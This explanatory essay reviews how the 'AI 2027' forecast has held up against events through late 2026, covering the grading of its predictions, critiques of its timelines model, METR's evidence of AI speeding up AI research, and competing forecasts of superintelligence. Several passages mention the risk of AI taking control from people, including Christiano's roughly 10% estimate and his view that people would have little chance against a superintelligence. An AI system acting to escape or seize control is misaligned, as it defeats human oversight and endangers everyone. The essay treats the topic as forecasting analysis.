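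Cyberattacks could have effects much sooner than most other uses of AI, because a criminal group doesn't need to retrain its staff, satisfy a regulator or wait for customers to trust it. Money would not be much of an obstacle either, since a typical successful run against Zero Energy cost $168. But an attacker would need a model without effective safeguards and would often face active defenders. Constantin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the December results by urging organisations to reassess their resilience now. Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses, but they then have to repair systems that people depend on every day, and that work moves at the speed Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

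## How has the scenario's timetable compared with events?

The AI Futures Project checks *AI 2027* by comparing measured quantities, such as benchmark scores and company revenue, with the scenario's values for the same date. It reports the result as a share of the scenario's pace, so 1 means events are keeping up and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, AI company valuations reach $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached that value in October. The increase took about six months instead of two, which is roughly a third of the scenario's pace.

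The group can then adjust the scenario's dates for the slower pace. The scenario's takeoff spans 2027, starting about 21 months after publication and ending about 33 months after. At 65% of the pace, these become 32 and 51 months, so takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This assumes that one ratio applies to the whole scenario and will not change.

### From 65% of the pace to five months ahead

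An early informal check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that essentially every prediction for August 2025 had come true by the end of September. Events had therefore covered about five months of the scenario in six months, a little over 80% of the predicted pace. But these were the easiest predictions to verify.

The first full grading, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), was less favourable. It put progress on measured quantities at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

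| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Computing power | Steady growth | Mostly on pace, except for the largest training run |
| AI's effect on the speed of software research | Rising from early 2025 | Behind, at about the level assumed for the start of the story |

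The average depends on how one weights the predictions. Seven of the fifteen were about computing power, and counting all fifteen equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group instead averaged by category, because it cares more about how capable models are than about how many chips trained them. That gives 58% to 66%, a less favorable result for its own scenario.

Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of predictions for that year. Respondents expected the best SWE-bench score to be 88% by the end of 2025, but it was 81%. They also underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

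By July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had added a note to *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* raising the overall figure to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the averaging method. Some of the rise since February may not reflect faster progress, because the group had dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, on which the scenario had done badly.

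The third verdict, in November, was very different. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's assessment of Anthropic to calculate that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate, which put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario.

The August and November verdicts can both be true because they measure different things. The August figure averages many quantities, including revenue, valuations and public opinion, over the whole period since publication. The November figure is for one quantity at one company, and that quantity is a speed, which can be high now even if overall progress is still behind schedule.

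More surprisingly, AI's effect on research had been one of the scenario's weakest categories in August. Some of the change since then was real. Lifland and colleagues considered a case in their November analysis in which AI made progress 1.2 times as fast in May and 1.7 times as fast six months later. But much of the change came from better evidence. In August the group had relied partly on a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that AI made research labour 1.7 times as productive. By the rule of thumb Kwa used, that would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. METR's evidence pointed to overall progress being 1.7 times as fast, a far larger effect.

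The five-month lead is also uncertain. In the story, Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress in January 2027. If software supplies half of total progress, that makes total progress about twice as fast, and a factor of 1.7 in November 2026 is at most two months ahead of the story. METR also said it would not be surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it would be making progress about 1.24 times as fast, as Agent-1 does in the story in early 2026.

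Technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the scenario is much further off. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own work. At an 80% success rate, the tasks in *AI 2027* are 111 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 114 times as long as those in Google's.

Most of that gap comes from the difference between benchmark tasks and messy real work. Naam also estimated the length of task that the same models would complete on METR's benchmark, and these estimates were 33 and 41 times the companies' figures. On that benchmark, the scenario's curve was therefore about three times too high, which is less than two doublings, or around half a year at the early-2026 pace. The difference between benchmark tasks and real work is a serious problem for anyone who uses METR's benchmark to predict when AI will automate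 research, but it is separate from whether the scenario's timetable is running late.

### What the story got wrong

Much of the story's description of 2025 and early 2026 held up. AI assistants that could book travel or order food struggled to attract users, as predicted, while coding agents spread quickly. The group considers the chapter for early 2026, "Coding Automation", accurate.

The next chapter, "China Wakes Up", matched events less closely. In it, the Chinese government combines the country's AI research into one national effort and makes getting chips for it a high priority. In August the group thought it would probably have heard if this had happened. The chapter's estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind was closer, since one comparison of benchmark scores put the gap at four months.

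The group's largest numerical error was about public attention. The opinion survey it had chosen as a measure showed no increase in concern about AI. Lifland and colleagues wondered whether they had picked a poor survey, because AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. They may be right, but a prediction deserves less credit if the forecaster changes the measure after seeing the result.

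By mid-2026, the company in the story can protect itself against professional criminal hackers and disloyal staff. The group judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached this standard, partly because they were not yet secure against AI agents, though the models themselves might be better protected.

The race between American companies is also closer than the story assumed. In the story, OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, but in February the group estimated the real lead at no more than two months. This matters more for takeoff than public opinion does, because a company with a small lead has less freedom to keep its best model off the market.

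### titotal's critique of the timelines model

The scenario's dates came partly from a model of when the superhuman coder would arrive, which was separate from the calculation of how long takeoff would last. In mid-2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of that model.

The simpler version of the model starts from METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that AI completes four times out of five. This was about 15 minutes in early 2025. The model extends the trend until it reaches the horizon that the forecaster thinks a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose ten years, and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic chose six weeks. The model then brings the date forward to allow for AI's help with research.

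One of the curves that the forecasters favoured makes each doubling of the time horizon 10% quicker than the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, the total for all the doublings is

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

In the forecast, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever length it starts from. When one reader reduced the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median date for the superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in 2026.

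titotal also argued that the curves fitted the past poorly. Run backwards, the model implied that AI research was going about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools had added between 3% and 30%. And the data could not show which curve was right. titotal fitted two curves to METR's eleven data points about equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite time horizon and the other gave a few months.

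The second and preferred version of the model began with the date when AI would match the best people on a test of research engineering. The write-up showed a curve fitted to test scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgement. For the steps after that date, the second version reused much of the first.

Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of these points and paid titotal $500 for finding errors. They agreed that a graph they had shared widely did not represent the model. But they thought it better to estimate important factors by judgement than to leave them out for lack of data. They also defended the idea that doublings get easier, arguing that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks probably takes less new skill than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. They said that even someone who rejected this idea should give more than a 10% chance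 of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. A revised version of the model gave medians of 2029 and 2030.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* adds that people can't avoid decisions that depend on such dates. Someone considering law school, for instance, has to guess whether AI will transform the profession before the degree pays off. This is a good reason to forecast, but it doesn't make any particular curve more believable.

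The first year of data supported the group's timetable. By the February grading, the 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation that reaches the superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the wrongly drawn graph. However, one more year of data does not settle titotal's main objection, that very different curves look alike over a short stretch. In August 2026 the group itself named disagreement about the curve's shape as one of the method's "huge weaknesses", and began to favour a different measure.

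### The five-year correction

By then the group had already replaced the original model. With median inputs, the version with accelerating doublings had put the superhuman coder in January 2027. The new *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, put it in December 2031. The group divided the difference of about five years roughly as follows:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates of its inputs, mainly how quickly the time horizon grows | 1 year |
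| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Slower growth in the company's chips and staff | 1 year |
| Counting chips for experiments as well as labour | 1 year |

The two-year item has two causes. The original model left out the growing difficulty of research, so AI that doubled the pace of research would have made software improve twice as fast forever. It also overestimated the speedup from AI before the superhuman coder. If that milestone brings a fivefold speedup, the original model put the speedup halfway there at about √5, or 2.2, and the new model gives a lower figure. About half of this second difference came from a programming error, and the rest came from a more optimistic assumption about early AI.

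Only about seven months of the five-year change came from AI progressing more slowly than expected, as the 80% time horizon had grown more slowly than the old inputs implied. The rest came mainly from the group changing its mind about how to model research.

The largest item now looks the most doubtful. If software supplies half of normal progress, METR's estimates imply that AI was making software improve about 2.4 times as fast by October 2026. The original story's forecast was 1.9 times by the end of the year. The group had good reasons to correct its errors, but the corrected version underestimated early automation by more than the original story did.

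### How the authors' own forecasts moved

The group's members make their personal forecasts by using judgement to adjust the model's output. The table gives their median dates for two kinds of milestone.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo, automated coder | Lifland, automated coder | Kokotajlo, TED-AI | Lifland, TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | 2030 (superhuman coder) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | – | – | End of 2029 | 2033 |
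| November 2025 | – | – | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | 2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |

In August Kokotajlo also gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher, which falls between these two milestones, before 2029.

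AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says that newspapers exaggerated how much later the forecasts moved during 2025. Several compared the scenario's most likely year, 2027, with a new median, and some credited Kokotajlo with results that came from Lifland's inputs. Kokotajlo's median did move later by about two and a half years, but it started from 2028 rather than 2027.

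In July 2025, Lifland moved his forecast later because of corrections to the original model and METR's finding that AI tools had slowed experienced developers. He moved it again in November after early results from the new model.

The return to earlier dates in April 2026 had more to do with events. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that new models had stayed on the faster trend in time horizons that began in 2024. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, which is the kind of judgement titotal had criticised.

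In August the group added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder would arrive, one based on AI company revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. For the second, Kokotajlo guessed that AI made coding twice as fast, that the extra speed (the speedup minus one) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make coding 20 times as fast. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

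Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same answer. But he chose the inputs for each, and the group acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. Other inputs would have given a very different date. Anthropic's staff had reported in April that AI made their coding four times as fast, and the group calculated a doubling time of about 3.5 months from the company's surveys. Taken at face value, those figures imply that the automated coder would arrive in early 2027.

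### The acceleration the model missed

The model's worst failure was underestimating the pace of progress. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. Less than three months later, METR's report implied that AI was already doing so.

A result that the model gave a 4% chance doesn't refute it, but forecasters should now trust it less. If another model had given the same result a 40% chance, the evidence would favour that model by ten to one. How wrong the forecast was depends on whether METR is right. If extra chips for experiments explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, as Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, AI itself contributed less and the forecast was less wrong.

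Lifland and colleagues changed both the model's inputs and its structure to find out what had gone wrong, but reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading explanations is that AI was already close to the automated-coder standard. Davidson also names unexpectedly large gains from coding as a possible cause, along with better performance at research itself.

The model's simulations offer some support for the second idea. When the group kept only those that matched a factor of 1.7 in November, AI in the median simulation had the research taste of an ordinary researcher at an AI company by September, well above the model's original assumption. Halstead had mentioned preliminary results in August that hinted at this. They came from P-Zero Research, which tests research taste, and Claude Opus 5 had matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. But the simulations only show which explanations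 are consistent with the model, and if its structure is wrong, they could support the wrong explanation.

Some of the model's input data were also old. Halstead had noted that the group had not updated its figures for the growth of chips and staff since December 2025. He also thought they might miss a temporary boost from improvements to the first stage of training.

Kokotajlo's median forecast for top-expert-dominating AI moved about two and a half years later in nine months, and then about a year and a half earlier in three months. The change of direction doesn't by itself make the forecasts unreliable, because a forecaster who could predict the direction of the next revision should already have made it. The size of the changes is more worrying, because a median that can move this much is little help in judging whether to expect the milestone in one particular year or the next.

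The forecast ranges were more reliable than the medians, mostly because they were so wide. In December 2025 Lifland gave an 80% chance that the automated coder would arrive between mid-2027 and 2085. The later revisions are all consistent with that range, but almost any revision would be. The August forecast of the acceleration was much more specific, and it failed within three months.

Lifland has tried to correct for unknown errors by adding time to the models' forecasts. This seemed to help in 2025, when his median for the superhuman coder was 2030 and the original model's was December 2028. But adding time is not always the cautious choice. He did it again in August 2026, just before the evidence pointed to faster progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that most forecasters had expected too little progress over the previous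 18 months, and that the best professional forecasters of world events were among the furthest off.

Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people should have revised their forecasts months before METR's report, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. The group's own grading had already put progress at 75% of the scenario's pace, which implied an automated coder in mid-2027, but Kokotajlo moved his median only one month earlier in response. In November the whole group moved its forecast for the superhuman AI researcher to 2027. If that forecast is right, stretching the scenario's dates to fit the 75% pace will have given a better prediction than a model with 33 inputs.

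## What do forecasters expect now, and why do they disagree?

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project revised its forecast. Lifland and colleagues all thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The group wrote quickly because it considered the subject urgent, and it warned that the modelling might contain errors, but it doubted that they would change the main conclusions.

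These probabilities imply a short gap between the two milestones. Suppose a forecaster gives the superhuman AI researcher a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 and top-expert-dominating AI a 50% chance. AI that matches top experts at virtually everything should also be able to do AI research. So the forecaster must think that if the superhuman researcher arrives in 2027, there is about a 70% chance that top-expert-dominating AI follows by the end of the year.

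### How the group gets to 2027

| Method | What it extends or assumes | Date of superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste in a straight line | The recent pace of progress, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff reports of their own speedup, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
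| Software uplift per ECI point | Growth in how much each point adds | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | An explosion driven by software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered *AI Futures Model* | Simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The straight-line method estimates when AI's research taste will be good enough by assuming that progress continues at its recent pace. This gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. The date falls in 2027 even without further acceleration because the recent pace is already well above the historical one.

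Labour uplift gives the latest date, and the only one outside 2027. The group thinks this date could be too late, because growth may be faster than the assumed exponential, or too early, because staff may overstate how much AI helps them.

To forecast automation levels, the group extended a graph that Anthropic published in September. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The forecast depends on the curve used, since a straight line through those two figures reaches 100% in about February 2028, while an S-shaped curve passes 99% in about June 2027. Even 100% on this measure might fall short of a superhuman researcher, because an AI that leads a piece of work may still need a person to choose the work or check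 the result.

Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index now seems to increase AI's contribution to software research by a larger factor than before. The group's method based on the index extends that trend in a straight line. If the speedups that staff reported over the past year are accurate, the forecast is December 2027. If AI contributed almost nothing a year ago, the whole increase happened in twelve months, so the trend is steeper and the forecast moves up to July.

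The earliest date comes from an existing model by Lifland and colleagues. They kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026, and took their median date. This is a reasonable way to use new evidence, but very few simulations had reached that speedup by then, and if the model was wrong about November, it may also be wrong about February. The dates get later when the group requires a speedup of 1.2 in May, since that rules out many of the simulations with the steepest growth.

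The six methods in the table agree fairly well, but they share much of their evidence, so they are closer to two independent forecasts than to six. Several use METR's estimate of the recent acceleration, and others use figures from Anthropic or its staff. If AI has contributed less than METR thinks, most of the dates should move later. Davidson's model depends less on these measurements, but it assumes the software explosion that sceptics doubt.

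### Superintelligence within a year, by extrapolation

Cotra had published a more dramatic calculation on 6 November. If AI's acceleration of research compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra reasons that AI already makes Anthropic's researchers perhaps ten times as productive, and that better AI will speed them up further, which will produce better AI sooner.

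The calculation assumes a lot. METR has to be roughly right about both the speedup and AI's share of it. Cotra's tenfold figure also assumes that the supply of chips for experiments has followed its past trend. The extra labour then has to keep producing progress as ideas get harder to find, and skill at AI research has to carry over to other fields.

Even if all this is true, the answer depends heavily on how the gains compound. At least two growth curves fit the speedups of 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November exactly. If the pace of progress keeps growing by the same percentage each month, it reaches 3.4 times normal in November 2027, and the year up to then contains about two and a half years' worth of normal progress. If instead the extra speed (the pace minus one) grows by a constant percentage, its rise from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months takes it to about 8.6 after another twelve. The pace is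 then 9.6 times normal, and the year contains just over four years' worth of progress. Whether four years' worth would be enough for superintelligence is a further guess.

Mowshowitz made a similar extrapolation for full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI with less and less human involvement, and also got less than a year. He listed several ways the extrapolation could fail, including wrong estimates, new bottlenecks and the companies deciding to stop.

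### Other forecasts from November

Paul Christiano argued for a slow takeoff in 2018 but now takes a very fast one seriously. In an interview on 16 November, shortly after joining OpenAI's board, he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development continues on its current trajectory (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He was speaking as a private citizen. By superintelligence he meant AI that is much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling.

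His other widely reported number, about 10%, is for a different event, AI taking control from people within a year (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In the interview he called it "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and said it would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. The 10% therefore allows for some caution, unlike the one-third, which assumes no slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, gives a third figure, a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can, with no one-year deadline.

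Patel shortened his timeline during the autumn. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expected AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and thought 2027 was plausible.

| Forecaster, date | Milestone | Deadline | Chance |
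|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2027 | Over 50% |
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November | Top-expert-dominating AI | End of 2027 | 35–65% |
| Patel, 13 November | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | 2030 | Expected, no figure |
| Christiano, 16 November | Superintelligence | Within a year | About 33% |
| Mowshowitz, 18 November | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2027 | Not far under 50% |
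| Tadepalli, 22 November | Top-expert-dominating AI | End of 2027 | Unlikely, no figure |
| Kokotajlo, 27 November | Full automation of AI research | End of 2027 | Slightly over 50% |
| Erdil, 27 November | Intelligence explosion from software alone | Within three years | 10–20% |
| Erdil, 27 November | Full automation | 2040 | 50% |

Assuming no slowdown, Mowshowitz would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028. He worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility, but he thought that giving it no significant chance was clearly a mistake.

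The last three rows of the table come from a conversation between Kokotajlo and Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, found that they agreed on more than he had expected. Both considered even the lower probability high enough that society needs a plan. Erdil expected that in 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. This would make 2027 a remarkable year, though such AI would be far from superintelligent.

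### Forecasts from before November

Forecasts made earlier in 2026 predate METR's assessment. The most useful one for comparison is Kwa's eight-parameter model, which METR published in February. Its median date for AI doing more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032.

The main variable is *f*, the share of the work that AI can do. Kwa assumes that *f* depends on effective compute as follows:

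*f* ÷ (1 − *f*) = (effective compute ÷ *E*)^*v*

Here *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the work, and *v* measures how quickly better AI leads to more automation. Kwa guessed that *f* was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, and that raising it from 50% to 73% would take 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute.

With values in the middle of those ranges, *f* starts at 37.5%, and each such step takes about 17 times as much effective compute. Reaching 99% therefore takes about two million times the starting effective compute. Kwa assumes that software at first becomes five times as efficient each year and that computing power grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that constant rate, *f* would reach 99% after 5.7 years, in the autumn of 2031. The full simulation gives a later date, partly because it assumes that computing power grows more slowly after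 2029.

In this model, automating a share *f* of the work makes human labour 1 ÷ (1 − *f*) times as productive. Cotra's tenfold labour uplift would put *f* at 90% or more in October 2026. With the same middle values, the model doesn't reach 90% until about January 2029. If Cotra is right, Anthropic is more than two years ahead of that projection.

Kwa spent only about 15 hours on the model and does not put much weight on the exact date. He is more confident that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. He built his model partly because changing one assumption about time horizons in the more complicated *AI Futures Model* could move its forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

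METR's 2025 pilot study of expert and superforecaster views is older still. It started from the observation that, if trends at the time continued, AI agents might match human researchers on difficult, months-long projects in under a decade. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, have since been among the worst at predicting AI progress. AI experts did better, and Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well. This is a reason to give superforecasters less weight than usual on AI, but a weaker reason to trust forecasts of a takeoff, because 18 months of strong progress could make people who always expect AI to move fast look accurate.

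### Trust in evidence that outsiders cannot see

Much of the disagreement is about how far to trust METR's conclusions when Anthropic withheld most of the evidence behind them. Publishing that evidence might not have settled this because, according to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain.

invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, treats Anthropic's coming share sale as a reason for caution, but still argues that a crude form of self-improvement is already happening and will grow. Distrust of one company's figures doesn't have to lead to scepticism about the general direction.

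Tadepalli has more specific doubts about the sevenfold labour uplift he used in an earlier explainer, which largely endorsed METR's findings. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, he calculates, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. This relies on the common assumption that research speed grows with the square root of the number of researchers. A sevenfold speedup is then worth as much as 49 times as many people, so the company could lose 48 out of 49 researchers and still work as fast as it would with all of them but without that AI. He suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject that trade.

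OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Under the same assumptions, Tadepalli estimates a labour uplift of only about 1.3, which would raise the overall pace of progress by 10–12%. He thinks the true effect is slightly larger.

This is a good challenge to the twelvefold speedup that Anthropic's staff reported, because a trade makes people think about what they would lose. However, the question compares the latest AI with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, so it doesn't measure whatever GPT-5.2 had contributed. The result makes Cotra's tenfold figure harder to believe, but it concerns another company, so it can't show what happened at Anthropic.

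### How much progress the extra research buys

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how likely a software intelligence explosion is. Erdil does not think the evidence justifies much confidence that one would continue through many rounds of improvement. Kokotajlo thinks full automation would more likely than not speed up progress a lot, and that weaknesses such as needing too much data would then disappear fairly quickly.

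Patel sides with Kokotajlo because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024, models could barely solve high-school competition problems. By the autumn of 2026, a model had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research suits current models even better, because mathematicians mainly want new understanding, while AI companies will accept any change that makes training more efficient, even if no one can explain it.

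He supports this with the history of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers already knew its central idea, attention, before a 2017 paper introduced the transformer, and Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier. A tireless AI that connects existing ideas might find many such improvements. But it is much easier to see that the pieces were available once somebody has put them together. Patel also quotes Ord's objection that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or discover profound new fields. Testing a promising new algorithm also often requires a large training run, which checking a proof does not.

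Chips could also account for more of Anthropic's recent progress than Cotra assumes. Tadepalli estimates that doubling the growth rate of experiment compute would by itself have made overall progress 1.24 times as fast. He also points to Google DeepMind, whose public models caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026. If better internal models were the main source of progress, the companies with the best ones should have pulled further ahead. DeepMind's catching up is suggestive evidence at most, because the company has other advantages and, as Tadepalli concedes, may still be behind internally.

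OpenAI's spending figures do not resolve this either. Patel reports that the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who use AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 a day by the end of August. The increase shows how quickly researchers adopted the agents, but not how much more they discovered.

### Data for everything else

Someone could accept all of METR's findings and still not expect superintelligence soon. Tadepalli points out that METR studied AI's contribution to AI research, while people with long timelines often doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that matches experts in every field. They expect a shortage of data from other fields to slow that step. Tadepalli finds this plausible but has not studied it enough to take a firm position.

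In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, a critic named Cindy Wu objects that training an AI to improve a score only works if the score measures the right thing, and that finding good measures is much of the work. Patel answers that some measures of general ability already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also argues that methods are often useful beyond the problem they were made for. Researchers built the transformer for translation, and it later proved useful for generating images.

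Patel cites a study he helped fund, which compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and from generating more data artificially, which AI researchers can do without being experts in other fields. If that continues, a superhuman AI researcher could also improve the data this way. But the study concerns general text, and filtering text will not show how a new drug affects patients.

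According to an essay by invertedpassion, companies already pay experts to turn their work into training exercises, which provide data that the internet lacks. In one example, an AI in a simulated office has to analyse a leveraged buyout and meet set criteria. Invertedpassion puts this industry at $10 billion and growing quickly, and expects AI agents to speed it up by doing more of the design. Invertedpassion still predicts that the resulting superintelligence will be jagged, meaning better at some kinds of work than others, because some work is easier to turn into exercises. Christiano is less worried about such gaps. He argues that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still learn from experience so well that people would have very little chance against it.

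### Forecasts of different things

Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different milestones. Mowshowitz lists several events that people mean by "timelines", including AI gaining particular abilities, its effects on the physical world, and the point after which people can no longer change the outcome. These events could be years apart.

Even the definition of a "superhuman AI researcher" has changed. In the original forecast, it had to match the best researcher at 30 times the speed and in large numbers. In November, Lifland and colleagues described it as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. A company might make that choice before its AI met the older standard, so a superhuman AI researcher by the new definition in late 2027 would not necessarily mean that the original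 forecast was only a few months late.

The size of the expected explosion also varies. Erdil describes the claim he doubts as something like ten years of progress in six months. Patel expects about as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which came out roughly six years apart. Erdil might consider Patel's version more likely than the one he describes. His 2040 median for full automation is also compatible with a 10–20% chance of an explosion within three years, because a forecaster can think something will probably take a long time and still see a real chance of it happening soon.

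### "No deliberate slowdown"

The AI Futures Project's forecasts and Christiano's one-in-three estimate apply only if companies and governments do not deliberately slow AI development. The overall chance also depends on how likely such a slowdown is. If there is a 30% chance of one strong enough to rule out the milestone for the year, Christiano's 33% becomes 23%, and the AI Futures Project's 35–65% becomes roughly 25–46%.

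Brinsa reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down in September 2026, arguing that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. In November Christiano said AI companies should stop work on better algorithms "right now", and Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

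None of these statements is itself a slowdown. OpenAI came closer in September, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over safety. But the condition is about the pace of research, which cancelling a release might even speed up by freeing chips. A safety check that stops a company's own researchers from using a model would matter more, particularly if it took weeks during a takeoff.

A slowdown could also become harder to arrange as AI improves. Christiano wants companies to pause until they can protect their models and research secrets. If someone stole a very powerful model, the company that built it could no longer make the world safer by waiting. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training method for a superhuman AI researcher built in the near future, and perhaps the model itself. Both see the risk of theft as a reason to slow down before the takeoff begins. If companies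 take that advice, 2027 could pass without a superhuman AI researcher, and the November forecasts would remain untested.
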